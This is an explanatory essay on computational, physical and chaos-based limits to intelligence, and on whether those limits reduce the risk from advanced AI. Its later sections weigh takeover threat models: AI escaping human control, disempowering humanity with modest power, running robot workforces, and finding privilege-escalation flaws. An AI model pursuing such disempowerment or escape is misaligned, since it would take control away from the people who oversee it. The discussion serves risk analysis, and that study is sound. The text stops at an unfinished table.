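The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* is a route-planning challenge with 1,904,711 stops, covering every populated place in two US government databases, plus a few Antarctic research bases. The number of possible round trips has more than 11 million digits. The shortest route found so far is 7,515,756 kilometres long, at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible one.

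Programs find such routes by starting with a complete trip and improving it. The simplest method removes two links, reconnects the pieces the other way, and keeps the change if the trip gets shorter. Better programs swap longer chains of links, or build new routes by combining links from old ones.

A separate calculation shows how good the result is by setting a lower limit on the length of the shortest route. In a round trip, every city has exactly two links. Suppose we keep that rule but allow fractions of a link, so that a city could have four half-links instead. Every genuine route still qualifies, so the shortest fractional solution can't be longer than the shortest route. It is also much easier to find. Extra rules, such as a ban on separate loops, raise the limit without excluding any genuine route. In 2007 a program called Concorde raised it to 7,512,218 kilometres.

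| Date of record | Best known route (km) | Maximum excess over the shortest |
|---|---|---|
| June 2003 | 7,518,426 | 0.083% |
| November 2008 | 7,515,948 | 0.050% |
| October 2011 | 7,515,778 | 0.0474% |
| October 2025 | 7,515,756 | 0.0471% |

The first five years of work in the table saved 2,478 kilometres, and the next seventeen saved 192. The latest record beat the previous one by 44 metres. The real gap may be smaller than the one in the table, because nobody has improved the lower limit since 2007.

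Some maps allow an even tighter guarantee. University of Waterloo's *Finding a very-close-to-optimal tour through 2,079,471 stars* (2020) describes a tour that is at most 0.00074% longer than the shortest. An agent can therefore find a nearly optimal route while checking only a tiny fraction of the possible routes.

### What the Unique Games proof rules out

Some problems don't allow such good guarantees. Suppose a manager wants to split her staff into two teams so that as many quarrelling pairs as possible end up on different teams. Computer scientists call this problem Max-Cut. Tossing a coin for each person separates half the pairs on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better method:

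1. Represent each person by an arrow of length 1 in a space with many dimensions. Give each quarrelling pair a score of (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between their arrows, and choose the arrows that maximize the total. A standard technique called semidefinite programming does this efficiently.
2. Cut the space in half with a random plane through the centre. The people on one side form one team, and the rest form the other.

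If all the arrows have to lie along a single line, the total score is just the number of separated pairs. Allowing other directions can only raise the maximum, so it is at least as high as the best split. The random plane separates a pair with probability θ/π. The method therefore keeps at least this fraction of each pair's score:

(θ/π) / [(1 − cos θ)/2].

The fraction reaches its minimum of 0.8786 at an angle of about 134 degrees, so on average the method separates at least 87.86% as many pairs as the best possible split.

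For three decades nobody knew whether a fast algorithm could guarantee more than 87.86% of the maximum cut. *Max-Cut without the Unique Games crutch* describes the state of the problem in August 2026. Guaranteeing more than 16/17, or 94.1%, was known to be NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm that did this would prove that P equals NP. Between 87.86% and 94.1%, the answer depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

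Khot's conjecture concerns puzzles like this one. We have many clocks and a list of demands such as "clock B must be three hours ahead of clock A", so setting one clock in a demand determines the other. If all the demands are compatible, the puzzle is easy, because we can set one clock and work outwards. But suppose that either at least 99% of the demands can hold together or no more than 1% can, and we have to say which. Khot conjectured that, however close the two percentages are to 100 and 0, this is NP-hard if the clocks have enough hours. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) calls the conjecture an iconic question in the study of how hard problems are.

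OpenAI released a proof by one of its models on 6 October 2026. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the proof converts any 3-SAT formula into a puzzle of this type in polynomial time. Separate papers show that guaranteeing more than 87.86% for Max-Cut is NP-hard, without relying on the conjecture.

They also settle Vertex Cover, the problem of guarding every street from as few corners as possible. A crude method is to pick any unguarded street, post guards at both ends, and repeat until every street is guarded. The streets it picks never share a corner, so even the best plan needs a separate guard for each of them. The crude method therefore uses at most twice as many guards as necessary. Guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard.

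Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains that the conjecture also makes it NP-hard to approximate a large family of optimization problems even slightly better than semidefinite programming does. Lean has verified the proof, though the day after its release apparently no human yet understood it. Other problems are even harder to approximate, such as finding the point of a regular grid nearest to a given location. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, includes a proof that it is NP-hard even to get within a factor that grows as a power of the grid's number of dimensions.

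These results limit what a fast algorithm can guarantee on every input, but it may still do much better on most inputs. Better guarantees than 87.86% exist for some kinds of Max-Cut problem, including graphs with a large set of vertices that share no edges. NP-hard problems also don't all require exponential time. The worst case is of little concern to an agent planning deliveries, but it matters more to an agent whose opponent chooses the problem.

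### A charge for moving away from the default

How much effort an agent should spend on a decision depends partly on how much time it has. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) gives the example of an antelope choosing which way to run from a predator. The antelope would probably be eaten before it had compared every path.

Their agent starts with a default behaviour, which assigns each option x a probability p₀(x). Deliberation changes these to new probabilities p(x), and the agent pays for the change. It chooses the p that maximizes

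Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/p₀(x)].

The first sum is the expected value, where U(x) is the value of option x. The second measures how far the new probabilities are from the default, and 1/β is the price per unit. The solution is

p(x) = p₀(x) e^(βU(x)) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. If β is zero, deliberation is infinitely expensive and the agent sticks to its default. As β grows, it becomes ever more likely to pick the best option, and an infinite β gives the ideally rational agent.

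Suppose the café owner normally orders from her usual supplier 80% of the time and a new one 20% of the time, but today the new one would save her €100. In hundreds of euros, the usual supplier has U = 0 and the new one U = 1. With β = 3, the weights are 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and 0.2 × e³ = 4.02, so she picks the new supplier with probability 4.02/4.82 = 83%.

| β | Chance of choosing the new supplier | Expected saving | Charge for deliberation | Net gain |
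|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | €20 | €0 | €20 |
| 1 | 40% | €40 | €11 | €30 |
| 3 | 83% | €83 | €31 | €52 |
| 10 | 99.98% | €99.98 | €16 | €84 |

She deliberates more at β = 10 than at β = 3, but the charge is lower because each unit of deliberation adds much less to it.

The gas particle in a box used to derive Landauer's limit links Ortega and Braun's charge to energy. Pushing the particle into a part of the box where it had a probability p of being takes kT ln(1/p) of work, or kT ln 2 if that part is half the box. Ortega and Braun's charge has the same logarithmic form, with 1/β in place of kT. At β = 3, the café owner's change of behaviour is 0.93 units, so a perfect machine at 300 K could make it with about 4 × 10^-21 joules.

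Real deliberation uses far more energy than the physical minimum, and Ortega and Braun allow for this by letting the energy per bit depend on the device. But their formula counts only the change from the default to the final choice, which leaves out most of the work of searching. Picking one option out of 2^100 equally likely ones fixes 100 bits, for which the physical minimum is 3 × 10^-19 joules, but finding out which option to pick could take 10^30 steps. Ortega and Braun leave the formula's relation to an algorithm's running time for future work.

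They do connect it to one simple kind of search, in which the agent draws options at random and keeps the best so far. The number of draws then plays much the same role as β. If the options' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of m draws averages 100 × m/(m + 1):

- 1 draw gives 50
- 10 draws give 91
- 100 draws give 99
- 1,000 draws give 99.9

If each draw carries a penalty, an agent should stop when the next draw is likely to gain less than the penalty. In Ortega and Braun's example, with values from 1 to 10 and a penalty of 0.02 per draw, that happens after about 35 draws.

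This also addresses an old worry about Simon's satisficing. If an agent had to calculate the best amount of thinking, it would face a harder problem than the one it started with. Ortega and Braun's agent searches until its resources run out, without making that calculation. Only an outside observer uses the formula, to describe what the agent does.

### Intelligence per joule

Several researchers have recently tried to measure how much intelligence a machine gets from its energy. Takahashi and Hayashi propose to count how many bits an agent learns about the structure of its environment per joule, and separately how many bits of influence it has over what it will sense later. They combine a thermodynamic inequality for learning with the fact that an agent can't learn more about its environment than its data contain, and conclude that an agent that keeps reusing its memory can learn at most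 one bit for each kT ln 2 of heat it releases.

That limit is real, but present hardware is nowhere near it. The measured values also depend on the benchmark, on which parts of the machine the energy figure includes, and on what counts as structure. Takahashi and Hayashi recommend them for comparing systems under identical conditions and do not offer them as a universal scale.

In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026) objects that an agent can learn a lot of useless structure. In a small example, three agents observe two random bits in each of eight rounds, and only one of the bits indicates the right action. The first agent learns to follow that bit, the second memorizes all four combinations, and the third memorizes the irrelevant bit. The first agent uses 16 erasures to acquire one useful bit and the second uses 24, so the first is 50% more efficient. The third uses 16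 erasures and learns nothing useful.

Djordjevic assumed those erasure counts instead of measuring them, and in a real task someone has to decide which information is useful. So far, this work offers bookkeeping rules and a distant upper limit, but it can't be used to predict how capable an agent will be with a given power supply.

### Measured returns to computing power

The historical record is more informative. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso studied chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein structure prediction and oil exploration. Growth in computing power accounted for 49% to 94% of the improvement in these fields. Steady improvement took exponential growth in computing, roughly

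performance = a + b × log(computing power).

Each tenfold increase in computing power then buys the same improvement as the last one, at ten times the price.

How bad these diminishing returns are depends on the units. Chess strength is measured in Elo points, and every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. If ten times the computing power adds 200 points, each tenfold increase multiplies the odds by about 3.2, so the odds grow exponentially while the rating rises in equal steps. The error in a temperature forecast is measured in degrees, which are not a logarithmic scale, so diminishing returns there can't be explained the same way.

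The study also covers particular methods over a particular period. A better method can shift the whole curve. In weather forecasting, for example, machine-learning models now run much faster than older physics-based models.

### Thinking longer and thinking in parallel

Since 2024, AI companies have increasingly spent computing power on letting a trained model reason before it answers. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest way to do this. Whenever their model was about to stop reasoning, they added the word "Wait", which made it continue. Its score on a hard high-school mathematics competition rose from 15 to 17 out of 30, then levelled off.

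Another method is to run many attempts and take the most common answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that its R1-Zero model scored 71% on the same competition with one attempt per problem and 86.7% when the most common of 64 answers was used. More reasoning doesn't always help. Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned, such as simple counting questions padded with distracting details.

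Parallel attempts are most valuable when a computer can check the answers. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt at a proof has a probability p = 1% of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% after 100 attempts and 99.3% after 500. A proof checker such as Lean can then pick out the valid proof. Without a checker, a correct answer that appears in only 1% of attempts would lose a majority vote. If p is zero because the model lacks an essential idea, more attempts don't help.

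The largest published example is the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved it in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or a hundred years of work by one agent running nonstop. Their proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and Scientific American reports that Lean has certified it.

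We can't tell from this single run how much the additional agents contributed, because OpenAI has not published comparable runs with 100 or 1,000 agents. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning which method he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related problem. OpenAI denies this. The dispute also matters for measuring returns, because a hint about which method works can replace a great deal of search.

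OpenAI's later results needed far less computation. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) cites the company's statement that almost all of its 372 October results came from a single agent and a single prompt. For the ten problems it had solved by 1 August, OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. Without that number, we can't calculate the return on the money. But a few thousand dollars of computation has clearly produced results that specialists had failed to find for at least a decade, and that computation was nowhere near any physical limit.

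### How chaos limits prediction

In mathematics, the problem statement usually contains all the information an agent needs. Predicting the physical world also takes measurements, and in a chaotic system small errors in them grow exponentially. If the initial error is δ₀ and it grows by a factor g at each step, then after n steps it is δ₀ × gⁿ. A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, which happens after

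n = log(Δ/δ₀) / log g

steps. The precision of the measurement appears only inside a logarithm. Making the measurement ten times more precise adds the same number of steps every time, and if the agent already knows the rules exactly, a faster computer adds none.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works this out for a ball bouncing between three round discs. Each disc has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them, L, are 5 centimetres. Suppose the ball is heading for a point a distance b off the centre of a disc. It hits the disc at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. A small error db in its position changes that angle by at least db/R. The direction of the rebound changes by twice as much, because the ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrives. By the time it has crossed the gap, the error is at least

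2L × db/R = 5 db.

Each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. An error the size of an atom, 10^-10 metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, which is enough to make the ball miss a disc. Heninger concludes that no intelligence, however great, could predict more than 12 bounces.

Heninger's figure of 12 bounces is too pessimistic because it assumes that the uncertainty principle prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. The principle is much less restrictive for heavy objects. For an 80-gram steel ball that takes a twentieth of a second to cross the gap, it would allow a precision of about 10^-17 metres, ten million times finer. Even so, this would extend the forecast only to about 22 bounces, so Heninger's main point still holds. Going from micrometre to atomic precision, a ten-thousandfold improvement, adds fewer than six bounces.

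Heninger wrote the pinball essay as part of a wider argument. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) question the common assumption that a superintelligence could vastly outperform people at almost everything, since even a mind with unlimited computing power must obey the laws of physics.

### How far ahead AI can forecast the weather

In 1966 an early computer model of the atmosphere, the best-known chaotic system, suggested that forecast errors double every five days. Meteorologists inferred from this that forecasts have a limit of about two weeks. A 2019 study found that cutting today's initial errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to only about 15 days in total. With a five-day doubling time, the formula above predicts that the same cut would add 3.3 doublings, or more than 16 days.

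One reason weather can be forecast only a limited time ahead is that small-scale errors grow faster than large-scale ones, because a thunderstorm develops much faster than a storm system the size of a continent. Suppose the error's last doubling takes five days, the one before it 2.5 days, the one before that 1.25, and so on. The doublings never add up to more than ten days, however small the initial error. In such a system, even the logarithmic gains in forecast range from better measurement run out.

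Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit. They ran GraphCast, an AI weather model, from 732 starting times in 2020. Since they knew how the weather had turned out, they could work backwards through the model and adjust each starting state to bring the forecast closer to what happened. The adjustments reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set of more precise calculations, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days.

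No forecaster could have done this at the time, because choosing the starting state required knowing the outcome. The experiment shows that some starting states lead the model to follow the real weather for a month, but whether anyone could identify one in advance is still unknown. Many of the adjustments also seem to compensate for GraphCast's own errors, since the same starting states reduced the error of another AI model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21%. GraphCast's grid squares are also about 100 kilometres wide, too coarse to represent the thunderstorms in which errors grow fastest.

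Real forecasts are still improving well inside the two-week limit. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the company's WeatherNext model can give an extra day of warning. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) found that by September the model had predicted the year's hurricane tracks more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. So the older methods had not yet reached the limit set by chaos, because they left some of the information in the measurements unused.

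Newer measurements also improve forecasts. *WeatherNext 3* takes in the latest satellite data directly and can start a new forecast every hour. An experimental version that Lowry describes produces 64 forecasts of each storm's track, and their spread shows how uncertain the track is.

### Controlling what can't be predicted

An agent often doesn't need to predict a chaotic system in order to get what it wants. Heninger acknowledges that professional pinball players do well by keeping the ball away from the chaotic part of the table. They catch it with the flippers and send it up ramps that return it predictably. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* takes this as a refutation: if players can keep scoring almost indefinitely, the 12-bounce limit doesn't restrict their skill. (Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, raises a similar objection to arguments from computational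 complexity.)

The same mathematics shows why control is easier than prediction. Predicting 12 bounces in advance takes atomic precision. If the player could see the ball and nudge it after every bounce, the error would grow only fivefold before the next correction, so she could keep it under 2 centimetres by placing the ball to within 4 millimetres each time. The same precision would be enough for a thousand bounces. She would still need at least log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of information per bounce, but she could collect it as she went along.

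If she corrected the ball only after every third bounce, she would need a precision of 2/125 centimetres, or 0.16 millimetres. Fast reactions can therefore replace precise prediction. The commenter mentions a robot that wins at rock-paper-scissors because its high-speed camera detects which shape the other player's hand is forming, so it needs no theory of what people tend to choose. Fusion reactors also use fast control systems to confine a chaotic plasma. Some systems can be controlled without any measurements. For example, a rigid pendulum will balance upside down if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough.

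*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos would also rule out successful human planning, yet people make plans that work without being able to predict chaotic systems. Chaos would limit a superhuman agent to roughly human achievements only if people had already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world, and continuing scientific progress suggests they haven't. In a discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, another commenter argues that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events.

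These replies count against the claim that chaos puts a low ceiling on skill in general, but they don't remove the limit on prediction. To control a system, an agent must also be able to observe it as it changes and push it hard enough in time. One participant in the pinball discussion notes that even a perfect Go player would lose to an average human who started with enough extra stones. An agent that has to commit to a plan in advance, or that can act only once, also can't correct its errors.

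Nobody has a practical way to steer a hurricane, but a forecast a few days ahead is enough for people to move out of its path. Over decades, a government could also stop subsidizing insurance for houses on exposed coasts, which would reduce the damage without requiring any storm forecasts.

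## Whether the limits matter for the risk from advanced AI

Some writers argue that the difficulty of important problems rises so steeply that AI can never become much more capable than people, and so can't be very dangerous. Others reply that the physical limits are too far above human thought to affect the danger. They worry that people could lose control of AI systems whose aims conflict with theirs, or that someone could use AI to do enormous harm.

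### Naam's argument from difficulty

The writer and technologist Ramez Naam argued in two blog posts that no AI will rapidly redesign itself into something godlike, because most interesting problems get much harder as they grow. His main example is computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard. Even the fastest and least accurate methods take four times as long when the problem doubles in size. Gwern Branwen quotes both posts at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, a reply to such arguments.

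Naam suspects that designing minds is similar. If the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence, he writes, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

That figure doesn't follow from his assumptions. It is √2 divided by 2, which would be right if the human team could build only something as intelligent as itself. But in his example the team has just built something twice as intelligent. Suppose that each designer has the same amount of time and works at a speed proportional to its own intelligence, I. If a team with intelligence 1 can build an AI with intelligence 2, then any designer can build an AI with intelligence

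2√I.

Successive AIs then have intelligence 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and the sequence approaches 4. One of Naam's readers, Paul Baumbart, tried various assumptions about difficulty in a spreadsheet and found the same levelling off in almost every case where difficulty grew faster than intelligence. Naam concluded that no runaway would occur.

In this model, though, "intelligence" means skill at AI research, and the last AI is four times as good at it as the whole human team. Branwen points out that improvement matters even if it stops, because it will stop somewhere above the human level. The model also keeps the hardware fixed. If each generation had twice as much hardware as the last, the sequence would be 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, even though the difficulty still grew with the square of the intelligence.

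### From hard problems to small effects

To conclude that AI will have little effect on the world, one needs more than steep difficulty. Branwen fills in the missing steps roughly as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. Anyone can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than other agents can.
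4. Solving slightly larger ones brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. Many AIs together also make little difference.

NP-hardness concerns methods that must find the exact answer in every case, which an agent rarely needs to do. In 2012 the computer scientist Jussi Rintanen described a planning program that translated a benchmark problem about satellites into a formula with almost 20 million variables and 70 million conditions. Excluding the translation, the program found a plan in 14.5 seconds and never had to undo a choice. Exhaustive search would need more than 10^120 operations for a formula with only 400 variables. Other formulas of the same size may be far harder, but planning problems often have structure that a program can use.

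An agent can also avoid the hard problem. Warehouse robots don't need to see as well as people if the owner puts barcodes on the floor. Similarly, a spy can read encrypted messages without searching through 2^256 keys. The documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the US National Security Agency could intercept computers in the mail and plant hardware in them, tap the cables between data centres, and get keys through legal orders, hacking or break-ins. AI can already do some of this work. Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI result in which AI found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them. Each flaw would have let someone with limited access to a computer gain more.

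An agent with better code, specialized chips and more computers can solve only slightly larger problems by exhaustive search, but many times larger ones where the work grows polynomially with problem size or where good shortcuts exist.

Small improvements can also bring large rewards, especially in competition. Shipping companies make a profit of only a few percent of revenue, so one that cut its costs by another 1% or 2% would have a major advantage over its rivals. Branwen makes a similar point about brains. A mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a person 86 billion. A cat doesn't seem to be eleven times as clever as a mouse, so extra neurons probably bring diminishing returns. People nevertheless control the planet and have driven many other species to extinction. Neuron counts are a crude way to compare minds, but the example shows that diminishing returns to brain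 size are compatible with an enormous difference in power.

Advantages also accumulate. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3,358, while Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was about 2,882. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% in one game against Carlsen. If we ignore draws, which are common in chess, and treat 94% as Komodo's chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. An agent that makes slightly better decisions every day for years gains in the same way.

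AIs can have a large effect even if none of them solves a harder problem than a person can. If a computer could run a human-level mind, people could run copies of it on all the hardware they had. A million copies of a competent engineer would change the economy, though no copy would be better at NP-hard problems than the original.

Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued that people who work on computationally hard mathematics would never run out of work. Branwen replied that chess and Go, which Myhrvold had given as examples of what AI had mastered, are also computationally hard. AI has since solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

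These replies defeat the general argument, but they don't show that AI will gain a large advantage in any particular field. Many of Branwen's examples come from races, markets and games, where a small lead can win everything, whereas a slightly better weather forecast usually reduces losses only slightly. Branwen concludes that complexity theory shows at most that neither people nor AIs are omnipotent, and that anyone who wants a tighter limit has to work out how much performance on real tasks improves with computation and what follows from that improvement.

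### Does Landauer's limit rule out a sudden rise?

*Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, a 2022 post on LessWrong, argues from energy instead of complexity. More thought needs more energy, so a mildly superhuman AI would have to expand its power supply before it could become vastly more intelligent, which would take years rather than hours or weeks. On this view, Landauer's limit slows AI's rise but doesn't make it safe, and in the comments the post's author still puts the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at 30% to 60%.

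The inference fails because machines still get much less thought from each joule than is possible. For each 8-bit FLOP, present-day chips use about 50 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. Software can improve too, and Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls to about a third each year. A program that needs a third as much computation can do three times as much work with the same electricity.

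The post also says that quantum computers are the only known reversible computers, and infers that nobody will ever run a superintelligence at home. But ordinary logic can be reversible too, and even irreversible chips have plenty of room to improve. At the maximum efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated for CMOS, 300 watts would support about 3.6 × 10^17 8-bit FLOP per second. That is 360 times Carlsmith's best guess for a human brain, and about four times the top of his plausible range.

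One commenter on the LessWrong post asks what AI could do with another 30 orders of magnitude of computing power that it couldn't do if physical limits allowed "only" 20. The commenter adds that a transformation lasting a week instead of a day would still be far faster than earlier ones in human history, which took centuries or millennia.

Jacob Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* draws on his estimate that the brain is close to the practical limits. A commenter on the post offers another reply, arguing that the energy from a single power station might be enough for an AI to disempower humanity, however efficient brains are. A gigawatt of Rubin hardware can perform about 7 × 10^21 8-bit FLOP per second, equivalent to seven million brains at Carlsmith's best guess for the brain's computation, or 70,000 at the top of his range. Nobody knows whether that would be enough, but efficiency per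 watt matters less when a machine can use 50 million times as many watts as a brain.

Energy does restrict how quickly hardware can grow. The electrical power that AI chips need has recently grown about 1.8-fold a year, and at that rate a thousandfold increase would take almost 12 years. A thousandfold rise in effective compute within weeks would have to come mostly from software, so the disagreement is about how fast software can improve. AI researchers could work much faster than human ones, but as Genewein and colleagues point out, they would still have to run large experiments and wait for the results, and the length of that wait can't be calculated from Landauer's limit.

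### Dettmers's case from hardware

Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for making AI models run with low-precision numbers, gives a more practical argument in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). He argues that chip engineering limits computing long before fundamental physics does. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can, and Dettmers insists that the definition should include physical work.

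A processor has to bring data together before it can use them, and moving data farther takes more time and energy. A chip's larger memories use the same technology as its small, fast memory, and are slower mainly because they are farther from the circuits that do the arithmetic. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient but help less with moving data. Dettmers says that engineers could easily build a chip that performs 10^19 FLOP per second, but its memory couldn't supply data fast enough to sustain that rate.

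Dettmers also believes that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Later gains came from changes that engineers can make only once, such as faster memory and numbers with 16, 8 and then 4 bits. If steady progress takes exponentially more computation, as the record in chess and weather forecasting suggests, better chips used to supply much of it. Unless chips keep improving, AI companies have to pay for the extra computation, and each further step costs several times as much as the last. He expected this kind of scaling to last one or two more years.

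Dettmers argues that a self-improving superintelligence would face the same diminishing returns as human engineers, so it would fill gaps in what technology can do without extending the frontier very far.

His point about memory is sound, since fetching two numbers can take tens of thousands of times as much energy as adding them. He is also right that the gains from lowering precision run out. NVIDIA's Rubin hardware does about nine times as many 4-bit operations per joule as 16-bit ones, but 4-bit numbers leave few bits to remove. However, the estimated ceiling for ordinary chips is more than 100 times Rubin's efficiency at every precision from 4 to 16 bits. That is evidence against his claim that chips can no longer improve meaningfully, though it doesn't show that improvements will be cheap.

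Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the AI cloud company Together AI, replied a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that large training runs often achieve only about 20% of their chips' rated speed, and running trained models often achieves less than 10%. He added that existing models had been trained on older hardware. When the two debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers again stressed data movement, while Fu stressed the performance that current systems leave unused.

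Fu's company sells computing services, so it benefits from optimism about them. The unused capacity is real but limited. Raising utilization from 20% to 100% would multiply useful computation by five. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, that fivefold gain equals about eight months of growth.

AI did not appear to reach a plateau in the year after Dettmers suggested that Google's then-latest Gemini model might signal one. Genewein and colleagues list AI results from 2026, including the Navier-Stokes proof, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in a single batch, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in less than two weeks. Dettmers's hardware forecast runs to the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge.

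*Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near*, an older reply to Dettmers, argues that physical limits restrict how good a technology can become, but its price can keep falling through mass production and experience. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a fixed task falls fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Computing can't become free, because chips use electricity, but falling prices could spread dangerous abilities widely even if the best models stopped improving.

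An AI that only fills gaps in existing technology could also do great harm. The Linux flaws were all such gaps, and finding them did not require runaway self-improvement.

### The argument that the limits are too high to matter

The argument that these limits won't keep AI from becoming dangerous has three premises: the limits are far above what the brain can do, AI will keep improving within that gap, and AI becomes dangerous once its advantage over people is large enough, even if it remains far from ideal rationality.

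The evidence for the first premise is strong if we consider whole machines. A data centre can be much larger than a brain, even if Cannell is right that brain-like hardware can't do much better per watt. Dettmers argues that human brains can't grow because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support larger brains in both herself and her baby. That limit doesn't apply to a data centre, which can have its own power station. Machines can also run faster than neurons, and a copy of an AI starts with everything the original has learned.

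Scott Aaronson has given a clear statement of why nearness to the ideal is irrelevant. In a passage that Branwen quotes, he writes that robots would not need to solve every NP problem quickly to defeat humanity. They would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that people got from evolution. If P and NP differ, the resulting limits apply to human brains as well as to computers. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* offers a reason to think the human standard is easy to beat, which is that the brain is slow and constantly makes mistakes. (Its author accepts that AI will soon be able to improve itself, but expects shortages of energy and data to prevent an explosion.)

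However, the relevant comparison is with people who have institutions, weapons, computers and AI systems of their own, not with one person thinking alone. Genewein and colleagues observe that human performance rises as better technology makes people more capable. In computer security, cheaper AI helps defenders as well as attackers. The size of the advantage an AI needs therefore depends on what it is trying to do and what its opponents have, and no theorem determines it.

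Hardware could matter greatly to this balance if AI needed far more of it than most estimates suggest. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* considers an AI that replaces human workers with robots it controls remotely. That plan would fail if each robot needed 10,000 high-end processors. At about 2.5 kilowatts per Rubin processor, including the rest of the data centre, one robot would use 25 megawatts, and a million would use 25 terawatts, more than all of humanity uses. But 10,000 Rubin processors perform almost 2 × 10^20 8-bit FLOP per second, over 1,000 times the top of Carlsmith's plausible range for a brain, so this case is unlikely.

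The weakest premise is that AI's abilities will keep rising. The distance to a physical limit doesn't show how close anyone can get to it. The speed of light is about a million times the speed of an airliner, yet airliners have cruised at around 900 kilometres per hour since about 1960, because flying faster would burn too much fuel and cost too much.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute for AI grows each year by a factor of 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from greater investment, and 3 from better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Investment can't keep growing that fast. Ten more years would multiply spending about 9,500 times, so even $100 billion a year would become almost $1 quadrillion, several times what the world economy produces. Without growth in investment, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year.

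Better algorithms could sustain growth for longer. If software can improve by the estimated 7 to 16 orders of magnitude, improving threefold a year would reach that limit in 15 to 34 years. But progress could slow much sooner. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that AI developers will run out of high-quality human text later this decade. Self-improvement could also stall if nobody can test new abilities as fast as AI systems acquire them. A proof checker can test mathematical abilities that quickly, but a good test in business strategy or medicine may take years.

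Ability may not rise in proportion to effective compute. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute, then tenfold annual growth in compute produces one step a year. If growth slows to 4.5-fold, a step takes about 18 months. If ability does rise in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially at either rate. Genewein and colleagues consider both relationships possible, along with anything in between.

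They nevertheless think AI is unlikely to level off near the human level, at least if we count groups of AIs. Enough fast copies of a human-level system, sharing what they learn, could outperform any human organization even if no single copy was exceptional. This would require enough hardware and a good way to coordinate the copies, but it wouldn't require abilities to keep rising indefinitely.

### What the known limits can settle

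Genewein and colleagues require an artificial superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and to do so in at most a tenth of the time. Such a system would still be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. They list limits from physics, logic and computational complexity, as well as more ordinary obstacles, including imprecise measurements, the time experiments take, and the time and energy needed to move matter.

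They add that we can seldom tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular goal, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain, or restoring the climate and wildlife of the pre-industrial world. The table compares two of these goals with tasks for which the limits are more informative.

| Task | Main known limit | What follows |
|---|---|---|
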